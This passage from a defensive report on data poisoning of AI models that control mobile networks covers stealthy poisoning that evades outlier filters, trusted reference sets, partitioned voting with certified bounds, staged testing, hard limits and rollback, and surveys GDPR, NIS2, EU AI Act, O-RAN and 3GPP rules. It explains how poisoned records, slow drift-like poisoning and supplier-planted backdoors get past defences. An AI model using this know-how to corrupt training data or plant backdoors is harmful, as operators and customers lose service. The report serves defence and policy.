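The carrier example shows why. The attacker has changed the 100-phone record from 60% to 20%:

| Phones | Recorded load | Forecast from the poisoned model | Error |
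|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 60 | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| 80 | 50% | 34% | 16 |
| 100 | 20% (false) | 36% | 16 |

The false record has pulled the line towards itself, so its error is no larger than the accurate 80-phone record's. If the filter removes the false record, the model recovers completely. If it removes the 80-phone record, the forecast for 100 phones falls from 36% to about 27%, further from the true 60%. Repeating the process doesn't help, because the 80-phone record now fits even worse and the filter leaves it out again. In real data, random noise could determine which of the two records the filter removes.

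Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same problem in four public datasets on loans, heart disease, house prices and household appliances. Their simulated attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and chose false records to do damage while looking normal. When the attack gave most weight to making the records look normal, most of the filters left the model with larger errors than it had with no filter.

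Some filters also rely on the operator knowing how many records are false. In a simple artificial example, one of these filters, TRIM, began to miss false records once they made up about 24% of the data, even though it had been given the exact number.

Poisoned records that look normal each do less damage, so an attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that supplying more is realistic with sensors and other connected devices, because many come from the same few suppliers and share the same flaws. A flaw in one vendor's base stations could give an attacker access to thousands of them. The need for more records is a real obstacle when the attacker has to compromise each station separately.

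*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that look up records in databases. The false values sit next to genuine ones, which makes them hard to remove with standard methods for ignoring outliers. The most damaging values tend to lie near the ends of the range, like the 100-phone record, or where the model's line crosses the genuine data.

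### A trusted reference set

An operator can avoid this trap with a small set of records that it knows to be accurate. Suppose engineers measure the load themselves in a busy hour and find that it is 60% with 100 phones. The operator can then leave out one stored record at a time, retrain the model and compare its forecast for 100 phones with 60%. The forecast is exactly 60% without the false record and 27% without the 80-phone record, so the operator can tell which one to discard.

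But the reference set has to include the conditions the attacker targeted. If engineers measured only at 40 phones, they would find a load of 30%, as the poisoned model forecasts, and miss the poisoning.

In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' tests, DUTI, which uses a trusted set to find the most harmful training records, did well on three of the datasets but poorly on the house prices. Their own method, BayesClean, needs no trusted set. It estimates how uncertain its predictions are and rejects records too far outside the expected range. It outperformed most of the other filters when more than 20–30% of the data was false, though all the defences protected neural networks less well than linear models. None of the datasets came from a telecom network, where readings taken minutes apart are closely related. Those relationships could make false records easier to find, or help a gradual attack look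 normal.

A reference set also helps against slow poisoning. In the earlier example of weekly retraining, the filter compared new readings with last week's average, so an attacker with three fifths of the readings could raise that average. If the operator instead compares readings with a fixed, trusted value of 40%, the attacker can't get a reading above 50% past the filter. The average rises to 46% in the first week and stays there.

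However, a fixed reference also rejects genuine growth beyond 50%, so the operator has to remeasure the load periodically. The new reference has to come from trusted measurements, because updating it from the stored data would let the attacker shift the reference.

The NSA guidance advises operators to treat gradual changes as more likely to be drift, the natural change in data over time, and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. This may well be right for most incidents, but it is bad advice for detecting slow poisoning. Operators normally respond to drift by retraining on the latest data, so mistaking slow poisoning for drift would lead them to train the model on the poisoned data.

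### Fifteen models and a vote

Filters can miss some false records, so partitioned training limits how many models each remaining one can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a version in which a hash of each record assigns it to one of *k* groups, and the operator trains a separate model on each group. All *k* models then vote on each decision, and the option with the most votes wins.

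The hash has to depend only on the record itself. If the software instead assigned records to groups in turn, inserting one false record would move all the later ones to different groups and could change every model. Training also has to produce the same model every time from the same group of records.

Suppose 15 models vote on whether to switch off a carrier, and 11 vote to keep it on while 4 vote to switch it off. Inserting or deleting a record changes only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. Three changes could turn 11 to 4 into 8 to 7, and the carrier would still stay on. A fourth could make it 7 to 8. In general,

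number of changes tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the operator first subtracts one from the lead. The lead here is 7, so the result is 3 either way.

The guarantee applies even if the data is already poisoned. If someone has inserted up to three false records, an 11 to 4 vote still means that the models would have made the same decision without them. An altered record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may go to a different group, so the same vote covers only one altered record. Even a unanimous vote of 15 models tolerates only 7 insertions or deletions, and a vote of 8 to 7 tolerates none. An operator could use a fixed rule instead when the vote is this close.

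*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also protects against backdoors if the trigger wouldn't work on models trained only on clean data. A trigger that does work on such models is an evasion attack, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The formula applies to choices between options, but a forecaster that outputs a number could use the median of its 15 models instead. By the same reasoning, three changed records could move the median no lower than the original fifth-lowest forecast and no higher than the fifth-highest.

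More models can tolerate more changes, but each one has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of images:

| Images | Training images | Models | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89% |
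| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 56% |

Digits are easy to recognise, so even models trained on a few dozen examples can outvote those trained on false data. For the harder images, adding models reduced both accuracy and protection, because models trained on so little data often disagreed.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the unlabelled data and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on at least half the CIFAR-10 test images and was still 89% accurate. An operator could use it if it trusts its measurements but not the contractor who labels its faults.

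This defense tolerates very few false measurements by telecom standards. A phone that reports once a second sends 3,600 records in an hour, and the hash would spread them over all 15 groups. Computing the hash from the base station's identity instead could solve this. All of a station's records would then go to the same model, and an 11 to 4 vote would tolerate three compromised stations, however many records they falsify. This works only if authentication prevents one station from posing as many others. It may also make the models less accurate, since a model might be trained without any data from a stadium or a railway line. The approach needs testing on network data before an operator relies on it.

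A later version of this defence, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both versions are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little left to gain. For false labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that a low to medium number of groups best balances protection and computing time if the individual models are themselves hard to poison.

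### What the vote costs

Losada and colleagues tested partitioned training as a possible defence for cellular networks, but they used the CIFAR-10 photographs rather than network data. They chose 15 models after trying different numbers with 20% of the data poisoned. With 15 models, accuracy stayed at around 80% as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 40%. Targeted errors, in which the poison makes the system misclassify images it would otherwise get right, stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the data poisoned but reached 28% with 40% poisoned.

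The tests used far more poison than the guarantee covers. They poisoned 15 per cent of the 50,000 training images, or 7,500, while the guarantee for 15 models covers at most 7 changes. The low error rates therefore show only how the defence performed against one published attack, and another attack with the same amount of poison could be much more effective.

A run with 500 models used over 200 watt-hours more energy than a run with 15, an increase of more than 10%. That is very little for a network operator, since a radio site that draws one kilowatt uses 200 watt-hours in 12 minutes. The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem. Accuracy fell to about 50% with 500 models, each of which had only about 100 images to learn from. The study compared the energy use of 15 models only with that of 500, so it doesn't show how much more energy an operator would use by replacing a single model with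 15.

Delay may be a more serious drawback, because all 15 models have to produce an answer for every decision. Losada and colleagues note that few defences are fast enough for Open RAN's time limits. An operator could run the models in parallel, but would need more hardware near the controller. The delay would not be a problem for an rApp that takes minutes or hours to act.

### Testing a model before release

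Developers usually test a model on held-out data, records that they set aside before training. If the attacker has poisoned the whole store, these records are poisoned too. In the carrier example, a held-out record for 100 phones might also show a false load of 20%. Measured against that record, the poisoned model's forecast of 36% is off by 16 points, while an accurate model's forecast of 60% is off by 40. The test would favour the poisoned model, so the test records need to come from a trusted reference set.

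ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) says that testing easily detects poisoning when the data are stable, the operator seldom retrains the model, and the test set is large and representative. Network traffic changes and operators retrain their models to keep up, so they have to keep finding trustworthy test data. ETSI recommends measuring performance separately for each type of case to catch targeted poisoning. For an energy-saving model, that could mean separate results for busy hours, business districts and each group of customers.

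A simulated network lets the operator test conditions that are rare in its records, such as a full stadium next to a failed site. But if engineers tune the simulator with poisoned measurements, it will reproduce their errors. Neither kind of test will reveal a backdoor unless someone happens to try the trigger.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from CISA in the United States, ASD's ACSC in Australia and other national agencies, sets out a gradual release. Operational technology means systems that control physical equipment in places such as dams and water treatment plants. Testing starts on separate infrastructure, moves to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then continues in live operation. A mobile operator could add a step in which the model receives live data but its commands are logged and not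 carried out. The operator could then let the model control a few cells before the rest.

Releasing a model gradually limits how many customers a bad model can affect, but it won't quickly reveal a small effect. Suppose a model gives one group of customers 3% less capacity, and that group's capacity normally varies by about 10% from day to day. Even if the operator knows the usual average exactly and the daily variations are independent, it needs about 45 days of data before a 3% drop is twice the typical error of the measured average.

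### Limits, fixed rules and human approval

A hard limit is a rule outside the model that blocks certain commands whatever the model outputs. It works against both poisoning and evasion, and the operator doesn't need to detect the attack first. In the slicing experiment described earlier, a backdoor cut the broadband slice from about 30 resource blocks to 3. With a fixed minimum of 15 blocks, the slice would have lost half its capacity instead of 90%.

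This limit stops the network from using those 15 blocks elsewhere when the slice is empty at 3 a.m. A looser limit wastes less capacity but allows more damage. The limit also mustn't depend on data the attacker can falsify. A ban on switching off cells "when load is high" fails if the load reading is false, while a ban between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. needs only a reliable clock.

The operator can also replace the model with a fixed rule when something looks wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting performance and safety thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control. When Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a connection-management xApp without an attack, its coverage rate was 54% higher than that of a simple rule, so switching to that rule because of a false alarm would reduce the rate by about a third. Frequent false alarms could therefore remove most of the model's benefit, and an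 attacker might cause them on purpose.

Human approval suits large, slow changes, such as an rApp's plan to put a whole district's extra carriers to sleep every night. It can't work for individual xApp decisions, which take less than a second. The engineer reviewing a change also needs information from outside the model, because someone who checks the plan against the same poisoned forecasts will probably approve it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can grow before anyone notices, and that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the system without it.

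### Rollback and unlearning

When an operator discovers poisoning, the quickest remedy is to restore an earlier version of the model. That stops the immediate damage, but the next training run will bring the problem back unless the operator also restores a clean version of the dataset. The operator also has to reverse any lasting changes the model made, such as changes to antenna settings.

Choosing the date to roll back to is difficult. If a rogue device began sending false data in March, provenance records can identify the last version from before then, but slow poisoning may have no obvious start. Rolling back too far discards good data and leaves the operator with a model that wasn't trained on this year's traffic, while not rolling back far enough keeps some of the poisoned data.

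**Machine unlearning** tries to remove the influence of particular records without discarding everything else. The reliable way to do this is to delete the records and retrain. Partitioned training can reduce the retraining, because a single false record affects only one of the 15 models. But if the hash spreads 100 false records at random, the chance that any given model received none is (14/15)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, so the operator would almost certainly have to retrain all 15. If the operator had instead grouped records by base station, false records from one station would require retraining only one model.

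Methods faster than retraining estimate how the unwanted records changed the model and adjust its parameters to compensate. The operator can calculate this correction exactly for a straight-line forecast, but usually only approximately for a neural network, because each training step depends on the steps before it. The operator might still have to retrain the model to confirm that the correction worked, which would lose much of the time saved.

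All these methods also require the operator to know which records are false, and they do not remove the accurate records of the poisoned model's bad decisions.

### What operators and power companies do

The government guidance described above is advice and doesn't measure how many companies follow it. Evidence from telecom operators is mostly indirect. Many of their AI projects are still trials, which are a form of staged release, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE reports growing use of simulated networks for testing. Some AI changes the network without human approval, such as the North American operator's rApps that tilt antennas. Operators rate their own data security highly, but these ratings don't show whether they sign their training data or keep a clean version to return to.

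Power grids are a useful comparison because a wrong command can cut off many customers at once. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand. They also say that larger utilities can try out AI tools on their own testbeds and have more structured checks before adopting new technology.

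The report's stronger safeguards are proposals. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions, such as automatically protecting the grid from faults, may need fallback systems and manual control, while customer energy reports could be more fully automated because mistakes in them do less harm. They found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector that would require such safeguards.

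*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, describes machine learning as a way to give its human operators real-time information and recommendations. A poisoned forecast would then affect the grid only if a person acted on it. Mobile operators could use the same arrangement for capacity planning and overnight energy saving.

Stewart and colleagues note that smaller utilities often buy AI tools from outside companies and lack the bargaining power to ask for changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure companies to negotiate for control over when AI features are switched on or off, but a small company may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

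## What do standards and laws require?

Laws protect subscribers' data much more firmly than they protect models from false data. Regulators can fine an operator for a leak, and South Korea's regulator fined SK Telecom about $97 million for one. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning, but it probably doesn't cover most models that control networks. O-RAN's security requirements also name it, but they bind a supplier only through a contract or a certification scheme. Government guidance gives more practical advice, but operators can ignore it without penalty. Standards bodies also publish studies, but the proposals in them aren't requirements unless they become part of a standard.

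### European privacy and network security law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any data about an identifiable person. A phone's measurements remain personal data after the operator replaces the subscriber's number with a stable code, because the operator can still link the code to the person. The operator must have a lawful reason to use the data, collect no more than it needs, delete the data when the purpose ends, and protect them in proportion to the risk. After a breach, it has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The regulation does not cover anonymous data. Hourly totals for a busy cell would usually be anonymous, but counts of a small, fixed group might not be.

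An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, is stricter with operators. They have to erase or anonymise traffic data, which include call records, once they no longer need the data to carry the communication. The main exceptions are for billing, and for marketing or extra services if the customer consents. Training a traffic forecaster isn't one of these exceptions, so an operator that wants to keep two years of call records for that purpose would probably have to anonymise them or ask its customers for consent.

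Neither law mentions data poisoning, but the GDPR covers some cases of it. Its definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration as well as disclosure. If an intruder rewrites stored signal readings linked to subscribers' codes, that is a breach even if nothing leaks. The operator would have to report it only if it put people at risk, which a few wrong signal readings probably wouldn't. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but this doesn't cover a false load figure for a whole cell, because it isn't about a person. A single such figure kept a carrier off all day in the earlier two-carrier example.

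The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on network security, covers public mobile operators of every size through national laws in each member state. It requires them to manage risks to the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of their data and services, and poisoned training data clearly threatens integrity. The directive lists measures such as access control, supply-chain security and secure software development, but nothing specific to training data. An operator could therefore argue that its measures were proportionate whether it signed its records and tested every model against trusted measurements or did neither.

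NIS2 also requires operators to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others. A poisoned model that switched off busy cells would probably qualify, but one that gave a group of customers 3% less capacity probably wouldn't, even if the operator discovered it.

### Does the EU AI Act cover network control?

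Article 15 of the AI Act addresses poisoning much more directly. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers poisoned pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in service, the developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The steering model described earlier, which kept avoiding one cell, is an example of this risk.

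All this applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure. The EU lists public mobile networks as such infrastructure, so whether a model that controls one falls into this category depends on whether it counts as a safety component.

Most AI models that control telecom networks are probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because they don't fit its recitals' description of infrastructure safety components. The recitals, which explain the Act's articles, describe these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A traffic-steering or energy-saving model is instead meant to improve performance or cut costs. Recitals aren't binding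 on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. There is still a reasonable argument that network-control models are safety components, since the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and a model that wrongly switches off cells could prevent emergency calls. The argument is stronger for a model that reserves capacity for emergency calls.

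The duties for this category don't apply yet. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Most of these duties will then fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An operator that buys a high-risk model has lighter duties, such as monitoring it and ensuring that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. A buyer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider, but changes that the original provider planned for and assessed don't count as substantial modifications. If a vendor included weekly retraining in its assessment, the operator could therefore retrain the model on its own data without taking on the vendor's duties. The vendor would remain responsible for protecting the model against poisoning, although it might never see the data.

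### Rules outside Europe

In the United States, Section 222 of the Communications Act protects customer proprietary network information, which includes whom customers call, where they are and how much they use the service. A carrier may use identifiable records to provide the service, but needs the customer's approval for most other purposes. It has more freedom with aggregate data from which it has removed identities. Federal rules also require carriers to take reasonable measures to discover and prevent unauthorised access. These rules address improper access to records, which a phone or partner doesn't need in order to send false measurements.

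The US has also dropped its nearest equivalent to NIS2's general duty. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to obtain training data lawfully and work to improve its truthfulness and accuracy. But the measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public, so they don't cover a model that moves phones between cells. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023 and has since worked on one for robustness in telecom networks.

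### O-RAN's security requirements

The O-RAN Alliance's requirements cover the same controllers and applications that the attack experiments target. An operator can cite these requirements in a purchase contract and reject a product that doesn't meet them. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reported in its March 2025 security update that it had added requirements for AI after analysing threats to AI the year before.

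The O-RAN ALLIANCE's measures against data exposure include keeping models confidential, protecting the data that AI systems use and produce, and differential privacy. Its measures against poisoning include secure sourcing and sanitisation of data, adversarial training (training on manipulated examples), and "data poisoning prevention". Its update the following year lists more techniques, including combining several models, making models explainable, and retraining.

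Both updates call the items on these lists mandatory, but the items are only headings, which makes them hard to enforce. "Data poisoning prevention" is a goal with no measure of success, such as how many false records a model has to withstand. Differential privacy is a specific technique, but a supplier could claim to use it with an ε of 5, which barely limits an attacker. Retraining on stored data can do harm if those data are poisoned. An operator would need to put its own figures and tests in the contract.

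The operator also has to cite the right edition. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications*, published in June 2025, reproduces version 9.1 of the Alliance's document, which had already reached version 11 that February. The ETSI edition has clauses on applications, interfaces, logs and certificates, but none on AI or data poisoning. A European operator that cites it could wrongly think it has secured protection against poisoning.

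Version 14 adds continuous security monitoring for AI and checks on models' dependencies, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026). It also tightens least privilege and sets new rules for rApps' access to data, which should help against a non-malicious rApp that has more access than it needs. The Alliance published version 15 in July 2026. Its main changes concern passwords, failed software updates and a link between base station units, according to the summary in O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), which mentions nothing new on AI.

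Testing is further behind. The same two announcements summarise the 2026 editions of the Alliance's security tests, and neither summary names a test for AI. The new tests cover encryption, certificates, passwords, access rules and malformed messages. Separate tests for the interface that rApps use do cover model training and deployment, but they check that products from different vendors follow the specification and work together, so a poisoned dataset could go undetected.

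The Alliance introduced its first security certificate in July 2026, for the radio unit, the part of a base station that sends and receives the signal. Radio units don't run xApps or hold an operator's training data. The plans for 2026 also included security assurance specifications for the distributed unit, which processes the signal, and for the management platform that contains the non-real-time controller. The specification for the management platform would matter most for poisoning, because operators usually train models on that platform. The plans didn't include a specification for the near-real-time controller.

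This order seems to follow demand. When the Alliance asked its operator members for their deployment priorities in early 2025, six concerned security:

- stronger encryption on the open interfaces
- protection for the link to the radio unit
- a certification scheme
- zero trust, which means checking every request as if an attacker were already inside the network
- security for the cloud platform
- management of certificates in networks with several vendors

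None of the six mentions AI or training data. The Alliance has made progress on zero trust, and by its own assessment its specifications reached "Initial", the second of four levels in CISA's maturity model, in March 2026. The rating applies to the specifications, so a particular operator's network could be better or worse.

### What 3GPP turned into requirements

3GPP has spread its AI work across many groups. Taksande and colleagues explain that one part of the organisation standardises base stations and the radio interface, while another handles the core network, security and management. In 2025, 3GPP was running a separate study to find where the groups' terms and features for AI didn't match (3GPP, 2025).

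An operator can ask a vendor to show that its NWDAF, the core network's analytics function, passes 3GPP's security tests, which are reproduced in ETSI's *5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024). The only functional requirement specific to the NWDAF concerns data exposure. The NWDAF combines data from many sources, so an employee who is allowed to see the analytics could learn things about a subscriber that they aren't allowed to know. The vendor has to prevent this, for example by masking data.

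To test this requirement, the tester creates an account, retrieves some analytics results and checks that they don't reveal a subscriber's permanent identifier. A product could apparently pass by replacing the identifier with a stable code, although the mobility studies described earlier show that this gives little protection.

The NWDAF also has to pass 3GPP's general tests, which cover areas such as protecting stored data, logging access to personal data and handling malformed messages. The specification adds no requirements on poisoning. The malformed-message tests check whether bad input crashes the software, which a false load report in the correct format wouldn't do.

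3GPP has studied more threats than its standards address. The table shows what happened to the main proposals from Release 18, and what a late draft of 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* (2024) recommended for Release 19.

| Release | Issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Exchanging data and analytics with roaming partners | Requirement: authorise the exchange, anonymise the data and limit how much leaves the network |
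| 18 | Choosing participants for federated learning | Requirement: access tokens |
| 18 | Storing models and sharing them between vendors | Requirement: a secure, authorised procedure |
| 18 | Detecting network functions that misbehave after authentication | Studied, but not specified in that release |
| 19 | Retrieving models that calculate a phone's position | Recommended: authorisation |
| 19 | Letting outside companies join vertical federated learning | Recommended: access tokens, with internal network identifiers hidden |
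| 19 | Matching users' records between participants | Recommended: a gateway that swaps internal identities for external ones |
| 19 | Tampering with messages during training | No new requirement, because existing protections apply |

3GPP later used the Release 19 study as the basis for work on requirements. The proposals that went forward control who may read data, retrieve a model or join a training group, which protects against exposure and keeps out some potential poisoners. Of the proposals in the table, only the Release 18 proposal to look for misbehaving functions deals with an authorised source that has become harmful, and 3GPP didn't adopt it.

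The Release 19 study in the last row has the same limit. It notes that forged training messages could make a model less accurate, but it relies on encryption and integrity checks, which don't stop an authorised participant from sending false results.

### Guidance, studies and work in progress

ETSI has written the most general standard on AI security, EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) announced it in January 2026 and named data poisoning among the risks to AI systems. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* quotes a description of it as the "first globally applicable European Standard" for AI cybersecurity. It builds on an earlier ETSI specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The scope statement in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) excludes systems that academics create and test only for research.

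The standard is therefore meant for systems like an operator's steering model, but it is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. Following it also doesn't give an operator a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose.

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) is closer to the subject but has less force, because it is a technical report with no binding provisions. It uses terms from the taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute. That taxonomy gives engineers a common vocabulary but doesn't impose duties either.

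The ETSI report covers load balancing, which is close to traffic steering. It describes keeping models disconnected from other systems during training and evaluation, and continuing to evaluate models that learn in service. It also says a new model "may" need a separate test bed because telecom systems are critical infrastructure. On exposure, it mentions removing private data from text such as trouble tickets, or replacing names with codes, before training. These measures would make an operator safer, but because the document is only a report, nobody can penalise an operator for ignoring them. Two companion documents are also only reports. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) describes the types of attack, including poisoning and backdoors, and ETSI's mitigation report covers defences.

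The guidance by the NSA, CISA and their partners, described earlier, offers the most practical advice. It is not legally binding, but it could still matter after an incident, because a regulator deciding whether an operator's measures were proportionate under NIS2 might compare them with published advice.

Other documents are at an earlier stage. The *Open RAN Security Report* from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists AI poisoning and privacy as open challenges. In June 2026, the ITU, the UN's telecom agency, reported that a study group had "determined" a recommendation on security requirements for AI systems, which means the draft goes to member governments for consultation before final approval (ITU, 2026). Even an approved recommendation is voluntary unless a country adopts it into law.

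3GPP's *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), for Release 20, was still an unapproved draft in November 2025. The O-RAN Alliance is working on secure AI and continuous monitoring for 6G. Participants in a workshop it held with 3GPP members and others concluded that standards will need to cover zero trust for AI in 6G networks.

### One steering model, retrained every week

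Suppose two operators in the EU share a network. One hosts it and buys a traffic-steering xApp, which it retrains every Monday on the previous months' measurements from both operators' customers. Each record contains the cell, the time, the signal strength, the throughput and a permanent code for the phone. The records also include each cell's load. The purchase contract cites the ETSI edition of the O-RAN requirements.

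Privacy law applies as soon as the operators pool the records. They have to agree which of them is responsible for what, tell customers how they use the data, and keep the records no longer than they need. The permanent codes are hard to justify because a steering model may need to follow a phone through a handover, but it rarely needs to link that phone to a visit to the same cell last month. Changing the codes every day would probably satisfy the GDPR's rule on minimisation without making the model much worse. The ePrivacy Directive may require more, such as full anonymisation of older records.

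The duties are less even once something goes wrong:

| Event | Duties that apply | Useful step that no specific rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the pooled records | GDPR report within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely; NIS2 warning if significant | None needed to trigger a response |
| An intruder rewrites stored records of individual phones | GDPR rules on breaches and accuracy; NIS2 risk management | Retraining the model on clean data |
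| The partner overstates the load on its cells | NIS2 risk management | Checking the load against a second measurement |
| The supplier plants a backdoor | NIS2 supply-chain security; O-RAN rules on signed software | Searching the model for triggers |
| A retrained model gives some customers slightly worse service | Probably none | Testing each new model on trusted records |

The dishonest partner is the hardest case. Its base stations hold valid certificates and send their reports over protected links, so they meet the O-RAN rules on encryption and authentication. The load figures describe cells rather than people, so the GDPR doesn't apply. The model is probably not a safety component under the AI Act. NIS2 requires the host to manage the risk but lets it decide how. The host's best protection is the sharing agreement, which could give it the right to inspect the partner's traffic counters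 and set a penalty for false reports.

In the backdoor case, a supplier can comply with a rule and still cause harm. O-RAN requires vendors to sign their applications and requires operators' management platforms to check the signatures. If the vendor or one of its employees planted the backdoor before signing, the application still passes the check.

Weekly retraining adds another gap, because a certificate for the xApp's software, if the Alliance offered one, wouldn't cover the data behind any of the 52 models produced each year. The operator could close much of this gap by citing version 14 or later of the O-RAN requirements in its contract, and by refusing to release the vendor's retrained model each Monday unless its forecasts stay within a set margin of trusted measurements from busy hours.

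Privacy law encourages operators to delete each phone's records soon after training, but this would leave them less evidence to trace slow poisoning. They could still keep anonymous totals for each cell and a record of which stations supplied data to which model. That would let them spot a cell whose reported load had drifted upwards for months, but with the phone records gone, they might be unable to retrain older models with that cell's data excluded.
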